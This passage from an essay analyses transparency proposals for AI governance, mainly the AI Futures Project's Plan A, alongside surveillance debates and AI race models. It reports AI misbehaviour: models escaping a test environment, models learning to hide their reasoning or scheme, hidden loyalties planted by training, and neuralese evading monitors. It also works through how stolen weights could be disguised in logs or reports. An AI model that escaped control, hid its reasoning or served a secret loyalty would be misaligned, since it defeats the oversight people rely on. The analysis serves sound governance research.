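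Brin replies that if powerful people gain more from each fact, they also gain more from each fact that only they know. Societies have dealt with this by setting elites against one another, as when regulators confront tycoons or trial lawyers sue corporations. Citizens can also pool their influence by joining campaigning organisations, which raises their common "Schneier exponent", so that they too gain more from each fact. Brin doubts that openness can be required only of elites, because elites would decide who counts as elite.

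Schneier is right that an equal exchange of information doesn't protect the weaker side. Even Brin's remedies depend on lawyers, regulators and campaigners who can use the information. Crespo's recording mattered because a court would hear it. Brin is right that power isn't fixed, and that secrecy can widen a gap in power just as disclosure can. His worry about defining elites is weaker, because a law can require openness based on a person's role. For example, it can require interrogations to be recorded without deciding whether each detective belongs to an elite.

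The two agree more than their essays suggest. Brin's talk for the Foresight Institute also called for transparency "aimed upward at the elites". Their arguments support public scrutiny of AI companies and the government agencies that deal with them, but neither gives a good reason to expose everyone else's private life.

### Stopping halfway

One commenter on the LessWrong essay predicted that any real attempt at total transparency would stop "exactly halfway", with ordinary people's lives made visible while those at the top kept their privacy on grounds such as national security. Those at the top would then use this advantage against anyone who tried to remove it. The essay's author replied that a half-finished scheme should be undone completely. But by then the people able to undo it would be the ones benefiting from it. The author also conceded that it might be necessary to abandon the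 idea if wargames showed that countries need secret services.

Another commenter pointed out that governments and large companies already watch the public much more than the public watches them, so supporters of transparency should concentrate on helping the public watch. Starting there seems safest, because if the project stalled after opening only governments and large companies, the public would be better informed and no more exposed.

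Even complete openness wouldn't make everyone equally able to use what they saw. The essay expresses hope that the public would have as much surveillance capacity as Google, but acknowledges that large companies might still analyse the data better. The problem could be worse in AI, because the companies under scrutiny also build the best tools for analysing large amounts of data. A citizen with a lab's training logs might have to rely on the lab's own model to interpret them. Campaigners and universities could narrow the gap, as Brin suggests, but only if they had enough experts and computing power.

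Some secrets also protect people from the powerful. A commenter cited an argument by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that if people can prove how they voted, others can pay them for their votes or punish them for the wrong choice. Making every ballot public would tell voters more about one another, but it would also give more control over the result to anyone willing to bribe or threaten them.

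### Do cameras improve police conduct?

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) reports an unusually good test of whether watching officials improves their behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 1,189 police officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. Officers largely followed their assignments, with those in the camera group uploading about 665 videos a year each and the others about 14.

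The cameras made no detectable difference. The best estimate was that they increased recorded uses of force by 74 a year per 1,000 officers. But the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 87, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, but with a standard error of 41, that also can't be distinguished from no change.

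Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras might have influenced both groups. But the researchers found no change in either group's use of force, or in complaints against either group, after the cameras arrived. Perhaps bystanders' phones had already made officers careful. If so, body cameras should have mattered more at night, when fewer people are filming, but the researchers found no effect then either. Their figures on force came from officers' own reports, so they couldn't rule out a fall in unreported force, though they thought a large hidden effect implausible.

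Other places have had different results. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, mostly from the United States. On average, cameras reduced complaints against officers by 16.6%, though the plausible range ran from 0.7% to 30%. Nobody knows whether officers behaved better or people just complained less. Use of force fell by an estimated 6.8%, but the range included both a substantial fall and a modest rise. There was some evidence that cameras reduce force more where officers have less choice about when to record.

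A later review, *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras*, covered 52 studies, 43 of them in law enforcement, and also found conflicting results. Use of force fell by 61% in one police study but did not change significantly in another by the same lead researcher.

These studies don't test sousveillance very well, because the police controlled the cameras. In Washington, the department issued the cameras and set the rules for when officers had to switch them on, according to the trial's working paper, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017). The cameras also pointed away from the officers. Lum and colleagues found that officers often liked the cameras as protection against false complaints. Crespo, by contrast, decided when to record the detective and kept the recording himself.

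The body-camera trials are evidence against the idea that recording people is enough to make them behave. This suggests that logging everything employees do at an AI company would achieve little if the company alone decided what to record and who could see it. Independent access and real penalties might change that, but the trials didn't compare different rules for who controlled the footage.

### Would anyone spot a dangerous AI project?

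Bostrom's necklace is best suited to catching someone who builds a weapon by hand. Frontier AI is different because only large organisations can afford to build it. Bostrom gives an AI race as a possible example of the problem behind "safe first strike", since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. He doubts that watching a country's own citizens would help much with dangers of this kind, and thinks it could make conflict between states worse. It might make treaties easier to verify, but inspectors could do that without monitoring everyone.

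The necklace would still record an AI researcher's screen and typing. But a reckless training run can look almost the same as a careful one. The difference might be a number in a settings file, or a safety test that nobody ran. Few of Bostrom's officials, and few members of the public, would notice it. The researcher's colleagues might, so this supports protecting whistleblowers more than it supports filming the whole population.

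AI systems also do some of the work themselves. When copies of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, a camera on an employee might have shown nothing unusual. Investigators would have needed records of what the models did and which computers they used.

Watching individuals could matter more once powerful models are widely available. If anyone could download a model that helped novices make a biological weapon, AI would have helped create something like easy nukes, and the danger would come from small groups with ordinary computers. Even then, a society could start with narrower controls, such as monitoring the laboratories and suppliers a weapon-maker would need, as Bostrom recommends for biotechnology.

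Letting everyone watch everyone would also be least effective against a government's own secret AI project. Officials would have the motive and the authority to exempt it on security grounds. The public could then be watched constantly without knowing that the project existed.

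## What would opening all frontier research to the public involve?

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended deal between the United States and China, proposes what it calls total research transparency. Anyone in the world could see nearly everything that a researcher at a frontier lab can see, including training code, network designs and experimental results, and could pay to run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secret, even from the lab's own staff. The proposal would not open people's private lives to the public.

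Axios' *First look* (2026), a report on the plan's release in July, lists the plan's main methods as slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI labs, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo put transparency second among the plan's principles, after buying time. The two principles are connected because governments that want to slow dangerous research have to agree on which research is dangerous. The AI Futures Project's biggest worry about its plan is that governments would decide this badly.

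### Two kinds of data centre

Plan A would split AI work between two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run finished models for customers, including chatbots, most AI agents and the models that control robots. They would accept any request but, to keep the model weights inside, would release only verified outputs from approved models. R&D data centres would handle training runs and experiments. These data centres are more dangerous because a company could use them to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. AI systems that do AI research would also run there, under tighter controls than customers' models.

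Technology companies would still own and operate the R&D data centres, but several companies would share each campus. American and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that every company's machines recorded what they did. Those records would go into two internal databases.

The opaque database would hold the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it works), some of the training data and some hyperparameters (settings such as how far the training algorithm adjusts the weights after each error). No human, including company employees, could look at its contents directly. The transparent database would hold everything else, including all the code, the prompts and the models' chains of thought. People outside the campus's security boundary couldn't browse it, but they could request anything in it.

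A third database, open to everyone, would record all the information entering or leaving the R&D data centre, what researchers did on its computers, and what members of the public requested. Suppose an academic suspects that a lab's new model is learning to hide its reasoning. She could request the training code, or ask an AI to search the internal records and write a short report. Whatever she received would also appear in the public database, where the lab's competitors and other critics could read it for free. She could buy computing time on the campus to test copies of the model that the lab had saved partway through training. She could also see the model's loss curves, which show how quickly its errors are falling.

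She would have the same access as the lab's own researchers, including to the model's architecture, which Anthropic normally withholds even from METR's embedded team.

### The one-megabyte channel

Everything sent from an R&D data centre to the public database would go through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second, and people would bid for space on it in a continuous auction. A megabyte holds the text of a long novel, so code and written results would pass through easily. The AI Futures Project expects the public to see almost all algorithms immediately.

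Weights are much bulkier. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes. Copying it at one megabyte a second takes about 23 days if the thief can use the whole channel.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says stealing weights over the network would take "decades". For a two-terabyte file, that is true only if the thief gets a very small share of the channel. With 1% of it, the theft would take a little over six years. To make it take 20 years, the data centre would have to limit the thief to about a third of 1%. A thief could also compress the weights first to half a byte per parameter, which would cut the time needed using the whole channel from 23 days to about six, though the stolen model might work less well.

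The cap therefore slows a theft but can't prevent one, so the plan relies on somebody noticing it in time, which is one use of the public log. The log holds a copy of everything that leaves, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something innocent, such as experimental results. The AI Futures Project worries about a similar trick in another of its options, where someone hides pieces of the weights in auditors' reports. Thousands of people could search the log for suspicious traffic, but a patient thief who split the data among many buyers might still escape notice.

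The auction would also give critics a reason to wait for someone else to pay, since everyone can read what one bidder pays to extract. A rich company might outbid its critics to delay an embarrassing request. Governments could address both problems by reserving part of the channel for independent researchers.

### Four ways to handle research secrets

The AI Futures Project sets three conditions for any transparency scheme. The United States and China must be able to verify the deal without trusting each other, the weights must be secure against theft by a determined state, and the public must keep its access to frontier models. The project considers direct use of a model perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn much more from it than from reading test results.

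It finds four options that meet these conditions.

| Option | Who can examine the research | What may leave the R&D data centres | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | Nearly everything except weights and much of the training data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary | Redacted reports, weights for the inference data centres, and the researchers themselves | 47% |
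| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or communicate with outsiders | Weights for the inference data centres, and almost nothing else | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody needs to, because large-scale research stops | No new research exists to leave | Not applicable |

The percentages are the project's own guesses, which it calls very rough. It says its staff aren't security experts and invites people who are to make better forecasts. It also gives no timescale for the leaks, though a covert AI effort would gain much more from a method that leaked within a month than from one that leaked after five years. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from very large datasets rather than from ideas that people can publish or remember.

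The 47% figure for filtered transparency is surprising. Closing the research to the public would reduce leaks by only 20 percentage points, because researchers would still know the methods when they went home. To reduce leaks much further, governments would have to confine the researchers. People outside would then hear almost nothing from inside and would have to trust the auditors almost completely.

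*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's authors, adds stolen weights to the calculation. It attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and data, and half to training compute, whose benefits a thief can get by stealing a trained model. It assumes that 10% of weights would leak under total transparency, 1% under filtered transparency and 0.1% under algorithmic security. Averaging the two kinds of leak, a covert project would get 38%, 24% and 7% of all progress respectively. (The post labels the algorithm figures as the share "defended", but the sums work only if they are the share leaked.) If algorithms and data accounted for three quarters of progress instead of half, the figures for total and filtered transparency would rise to about 53% and 36%.

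The same post estimates that 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world under total transparency, 40% under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security, which would give outsiders only an occasional one-bit signal, such as yes or no. By these estimates, total transparency would leak 14 percentage points more progress than filtered transparency and release 50 points more safety information.

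The two scales measure different things, so this trade may be worse than it looks. A single leaked method could do more harm than many published reports could undo. The 40% also depends on how much the auditors' reports leave out. With very light redaction, filtered transparency is close to total transparency. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study suggest that companies would want to remove a lot. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese sides would approve the reports, and they might allow more or less than a company would.

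The AI Futures Project doesn't regard total transparency as essential. In the comments under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, its reply to a critic who works at an AI lab, one author called total transparency the best option but wrote that the rest of Plan A could work with a weaker form.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

The AI Futures Project expects the main benefit to be better criticism of safety cases. Under its deal, governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to develop yet and make awkward choices about particular methods, such as a network design that learns from less data but is easier to interpret. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could publish their own analyses, and judges could better review the regulators' actions.

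*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR researcher on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues from experience with METR's questionnaires that auditors can't ask about what they don't suspect, whereas if research were open, scientists wouldn't need to predict which facts would turn out to be relevant.

They could also talk to one another from the first day. In METR's first embedded exercise, in which it tested a company's defences from the inside, only one employee was allowed to know how the work was going. For three weeks he hid what he knew in meetings with his own manager. People working in such secrecy can't easily ask a colleague whether they have misunderstood something.

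The researcher would benefit professionally from better access, but METR's experience with its risk report supports the argument. Openness can't guarantee that regulators would use the criticism.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how regulators might fail. An Indian company releases a model that seems slightly more capable than expected, with a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce the method. The American regulator has 200 staff, but 50 of them joined because they care about a floating data centre that is harming fish. By the time it contacts the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme. The president, already busy with a war and a conference on the harm to fish, would have to threaten other world leaders to get the technique withdrawn.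 The commenter doubted that regulators working like this could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

Part of this story wouldn't happen if Plan A worked as designed, because academics could request the Indian company's code instead of relying on its paper. But the rest could happen even with perfect records. The AI Futures Project takes the problem seriously and has written an alternative version of its scenario in which regulators approve flawed safety cases, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

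### Who would do the safety research?

Only a small fraction of the people qualified to do alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) can currently study the latest models from the inside. Most of them work at universities, nonprofits or companies behind the frontier. Under Plan A, they could all buy computing time, experiment on the newest models and see everyone else's results.

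Opening frontier research to the public would help safety research, but less than the number of newcomers suggests. Frontier experiments are expensive, so a university would need a grant to make much use of its right to run them. The plan would also help people who wanted to make models more capable, because access would not be limited to safety researchers.

Companies might do less safety research themselves. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* acknowledges that a company would have little reason to pay for a safety technique if its competitors could use it immediately. The paper's preferred remedy is large public subsidies for alignment research. Another is a temporary patent that would let a company deploy more capable models if it had invented a safety technique.

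The AI Futures Project also expects some "safety theatre". Tests of whether a model lies or cheats can embarrass the company that made it, so a company that had to publish every result might run easier tests. (A later section discusses how people behave when they know others are watching.) Under filtered transparency, the company would share bad results only with auditors and some other companies. Outsiders could reduce the problem by running the harder tests themselves, but employees often know best where to look for problems.

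### Can a company hide a loyalty in its model?

A secret loyalty is a hidden aim that someone trains into a model so that it serves them instead of its users. A model might give most customers honest advice but quietly sabotage critics of the company that built it, or help one politician stay in power. The danger would grow as governments and armies came to depend on AI.

Training gives a model its values, so a company can hide a model's loyalty by not publishing the part of the training that produced it. The AI Futures Project argues that total transparency "basically kills this threat", because American and Chinese monitors would record and publish every step of training, and the two governments would have to collude to keep a secret. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working in private would be less reliable. If American companies gave their models a political bias that the American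 government shared, the government's auditors might ignore it, and the Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice or might not care.

This claim is too strong, because the opaque database would contain most of the training data. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of its authors admitted this and wrote that people could fully audit the data only by having AI systems read it. Someone could use the data to plant a hidden loyalty in a model while the published code looked normal. The public would then depend on the AI that searched the data, which might have a hidden loyalty too.

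Two commenters doubted that code and data were the best things to examine. One preferred the weights, because more of today's tools for studying a model's internal workings need only those. The other pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that code and data don't show how a model will generalise what it learned from rewards. Under Plan A, outsiders could test a model's behaviour but couldn't inspect its weights.

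The AI Futures Project has a good reason to keep the weights closed, because someone who has a finished model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less compute than it takes to build a new model from published code. Even with the weights closed, total transparency would make secret loyalties harder to plant, since a conspirator would have to deceive two governments' monitors as well as any researcher who became suspicious. That would be a substantial improvement on secrecy inside a single company, but it would not eliminate the threat.

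### Catching people who break the rules

Public records would also make rules easier to enforce. A company planning an illegal training run can study how a small team of auditors works and look for gaps, but it can't predict what thousands of strangers will do with its logs. The AI Futures Project expects that overstretched government auditors would be much easier for companies to outwit than the public.

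Regulators could also write simpler rules. Many AI companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its reasoning. Nobody has defined "too much", and several companies have reported doing some of this training by accident. Planned Obsolescence argues that if research were open, nobody would have to define every borderline case in advance, because competitors and other experts could see what a company was doing and complain while it was happening.

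Public scrutiny works best for rules whose purpose everyone accepts. If companies disagreed about what a vague rule meant, more observers could produce more accusations without settling any of them. Openness would at least let people judge the regulators too. If a company complained of political persecution, the public and the courts could use the evidence to judge whether the regulator was punishing an enemy or doing its job.

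Plan A expects the public in China, too, to see what regulators are doing and why. The critic Séb Krier doubts that this would work there, and asked whether the plan was based on knowledge of how the Chinese state works. The reply he received explained why China might want a deal, but not why its officials would accept public scrutiny. Public logs also wouldn't cover a covert project outside the monitored campuses, so governments would have to find such projects in other ways.

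### Methods that nobody can take back

The AI Futures Project accepts that total transparency would give covert projects most new algorithms. It still prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. To limit what those projects gain, it wants regulators to hold back research on algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count and guard.

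But that would leave the world with many more chips with which to resume the race if the deal collapsed. According to Mowshowitz, the critic Tom Davidson worries about this "dry tinder". To address this, Plan A proposes putting each country's new data centres near the other's territory, so that they would be easy to destroy if the deal failed.

The leaks matter less if dangerous AI continues to need enormous amounts of compute, because a published method is then of limited use to anyone without a large data centre. One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge as the United States has long restricted knowledge about military radar and nuclear weapons. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions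 would probably leave the public less able to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another commenter guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. That would make the worry less urgent, though a single exception would be enough to prove the first commenter right.

A newly published technique might also make existing open-weight models dangerous. Anyone can download these models, and nobody could recall the copies. Plan A's ban on further advanced open-weight models would not affect those already on people's computers.

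Another commenter argued that uncertainty is a reason to avoid total transparency, which would be impossible to reverse. This is one of the best arguments for starting with filtered transparency. Governments could publish more later, but they couldn't take back research that covert projects had already read. The drawback is that the first safety cases would get less scrutiny, so a serious early mistake might be missed.

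Krier objects that companies won't invent things if they have to give them away. The AI Futures Project replies that it wants to weaken the incentive to invent new algorithms. The next section considers whether this would slow the race. But companies might also disguise what they do. A commenter pointed out that it would be hard to define "research" once everyone was trying to stay just outside the definition, and that companies might favour methods that work only with their own private data or hardware. Regulators would then have more to argue about, and rivals would learn less.

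Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of Plan A but said he loved its push for more transparency. Planned Obsolescence expects that governments will probably have to settle for a weaker system of outside auditors, because total transparency would eliminate most of the value of the companies' secrets and much of America's lead over China.

### Who decides what to ban?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has no procedure for what should happen if the whole world sees a dangerous new method on the day a lab discovers it.

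The plan's story of a Chinese breakthrough in continual learning shows the difficulty. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while their American counterparts find it frightening and want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that would bind both countries. More generally, in the scenario, the world would ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

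1a3orn objects that agreements exist to replace this sort of contest. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to let a country win a case that it would lose in a test of strength. Under Plan A, each side could also destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own, so an escalating dispute could wreck both economies. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The writer does not think the gap is an easily fixed oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If other countries had the deciding vote, both might refuse to sign.

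Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the right choice. He offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one that worked. He argued that even without one, countries that could see each other's research would be much better off than they are now, though they would have to improvise case by case.

1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would itself put governments off signing. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable partly because radar can show both sides whether missiles are in the air. With AI, the warning would come from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. A government might reasonably fear that its rival would destroy the data centres for some unrelated reason and use the experts' findings as a pretext.

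Kokotajlo is right that two governments looking at the same evidence are less likely to panic over rumours. But in the continual-learning story, both sides know the facts and disagree about how much risk to accept, so more transparency wouldn't resolve the disagreement. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* expresses the hope that each country's regulators would compare their rules and negotiate until these matched, without a global regulator. That might be enough for routine differences, but it seems less likely to work when one country expects to make a fortune from a method that the other wants to ban.

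Richard Ngo, who commented on the plan as it developed, has a related complaint. Mowshowitz reports that Ngo called the scenario an optimistic forecast and found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. The scenario's wise bans could be goals or predictions. If they are predictions, the AI Futures Project needs to explain why bargaining power would favour the safer choice, since the country with the most to gain from a dangerous method might also be the strongest.

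The missing procedure is more serious because Plan A publishes research as it happens, so covert projects would find out about continual learning at the same time as the regulators. If the president and Xi then took three months to agree on a ban, the ban would stop work in the monitored data centres, but covert projects would already have had the method for three months.

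## Does seeing a rival's progress slow a race or speed it up?

Plan A's designers expect companies and governments to compete less fiercely once they can see one another's research. The main theoretical objection is that a developer who sees a rival close behind may cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically. Later work has found conditions under which seeing a rival's progress makes a race safer.

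### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

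Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the *enmity* between the teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, overtaking is worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. These are equal when *s* = *d*/*e*. That is the highest safety level, up to the maximum of 1, that the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake.

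With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 and still expect to win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it tried 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win.

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
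| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

The leading team can maintain twice as much safety if its lead doubles or the enmity between the teams halves. If the teams are exactly level, competition drives their safety to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, teams don't even know their own. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

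| Maximum capability | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows where it stands, because teams then can't tell whether a risk is worth taking. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so the danger comes when every team happens to be weak. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, even very capable teams take risks when they are closely matched.

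Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but this finding is of limited use for policy because nobody can make a lab forget its own test results. The realistic choice is whether labs keep their capabilities private or make them public, and the formulas' results on that choice are mixed. In the first row of the table, publishing everyone's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

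### When luck decides part of the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number, *m*, represents how *decisive* the race is. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, this chance approaches 100%, as in the older model.

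In their main example, where enmity is high (0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. States that discover they are far apart have less reason to gamble, but those that discover they are close may drop their precautions. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and dropping precautions gains a state little, so the first effect is stronger.

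Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had only four, when it had 40 itself. Credible disclosure might have prevented that rush. But accurate information started a different race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had treated as a low priority.

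These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because its authors picked them. The missile case also shows why the weaker side may not want to disclose. To calm the Americans, the Soviet government would have had to prove that its boasts were false.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race, or whose rivals had made unsafe moves, were more inclined to develop unsafely themselves, even if they weren't generally fond of risk. This casts some doubt on the idea that developers who fall behind will give up, but the finding comes from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so it is only suggestive. If governments behave the same way, showing a laggard how far behind it is could make it more reckless. The paper still recommends more transparency and monitoring, along with credible commitments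 to safety, because much of the unsafe behaviour was a response to what rivals did.

### Watching in time to respond

Letting rivals see each other's capability has different effects from letting them see each other's level of caution. In the worked example above, the rivals see each other's capability but cannot make a deal about safety. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader gets an expected value of 0.4 and the follower gets 0.2. If both promised complete safety, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5.

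The follower would be tempted to cheat, since secretly lowering its safety to just under 0.8 would let it win and get almost 0.8. But if the leader could see this and lower its own safety in response, the two would move back towards the original outcome, and the follower would end up with about 0.2, less than if it had kept its promise. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements like this but don't model them, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust needed to reach one.

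*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI and can change speed at any time in response to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low enough, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and they can pace themselves to match safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either behaviour can sustain itself, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

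The pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh construct works only if racing is risky enough. If profits would grow by 20% a year when both companies race and by 10% when both keep to the safe pace, racing must carry a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10% a year. This threshold is high because the companies in their model care only about profit. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at lower risks.

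Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide a new model until it deploys it. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a cheating company can build a larger lead before its rival finds out, and a longer delay makes cheating more tempting. This is a strong argument for letting rivals, or someone they trust, see the models that companies use only in-house, which outsiders currently know least about.

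When a lab discloses a safety problem by warning about a dangerous ability, it also reveals that somebody has built it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, says it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

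Ding models a lab that can publish proof of a danger without revealing how advanced its research is. Suppose that 60% of labs with such proof are advanced, and that a rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab is advanced. If the rival always sped up after a warning, many advanced labs would stay silent because they have the most to lose. Fewer than half of the warnings would then come from advanced labs, so the rival would no longer gain by speeding up. In the model's equilibrium, some labs therefore keep dangers to themselves, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not others.

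Rewarding labs for reporting produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. A confidential channel can reduce this effect. Ding also finds that if a lab's only reason to warn is to get a danger fixed, its warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident even though they sometimes provoke a rival. The lab would suffer from the accident too, so it would warn only if the fix was worth more than the added risk. If outside rewards are large, a lab may report to collect them even when its warning does more harm than good.

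### What happens when everyone has the methods?

Publishing methods goes further than either kind of disclosure, because it gives rivals new abilities as well as information. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* analysed this in 2017, when most leading companies still published much of their research. He expected openness to be good in the short run, since more people could use existing techniques at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, companies might invest less in research if they couldn't keep the results to themselves, though they would also spend less effort rediscovering what others knew.

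Bostrom worries that openness would make the last stages of the race much closer. If everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their chips and data. He imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to build and test, and that nobody can start on until the AI is finished. In a close race, a careful developer that stopped for six months would lose the lead. It would also lose the lead if a safe version of its AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without precautions.

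Bostrom sees a political benefit in openness, because it would make a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. He also favours openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, even in the long run. He has doubts about openness in code, science and possibly capabilities. He points out that safety research tends to be open already, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research.

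The AI Futures Project argues nearly the opposite. Companies race to find better algorithms because algorithms are their main advantage over one another. If Plan A forced them to share every algorithm at once, a discovery would give its inventor little advantage. Regulators would also limit the pace of research directly, so the weaker incentive is meant as a backup.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula helps to show why the two sides disagree. Bostrom expects shared methods to shrink the gap between developers. If the gap fell from 0.2 to 0.05 while enmity stayed at 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 90%. The AI Futures Project expects sharing to make coming second less bad, which amounts to lower enmity. If enmity also fell to 0.05, the leader could choose complete safety. The effect of sharing on the chance of disaster therefore depends on whether the gap or enmity falls faster.

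The AI Futures Project may well be right about companies, because a company that can copy a rival's discovery the same day loses less by not making it first. The argument is weaker for states. A government that fears what its rival would do with powerful AI will still fear it if both have the same algorithms, especially if the rival has more chips to run them on.

The AI Futures Project tests its argument on "neuralese", reasoning in a form that humans can't read. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in ordinary language so people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. But each company has a reason to look for more efficient alternatives, if only because it fears that others will. The assurances that four companies gave METR about their current models don't reveal what their researchers might be trying.

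Under total research transparency, a company would see at once if a competitor was seriously pursuing neuralese, so it wouldn't need its own programme as insurance. It would also gain little by going first, because its competitors would soon share the advantage and its own models would be harder to monitor. If auditors alone could see the research, the advantage would remain private, and a company that had already invested in neuralese would have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless.

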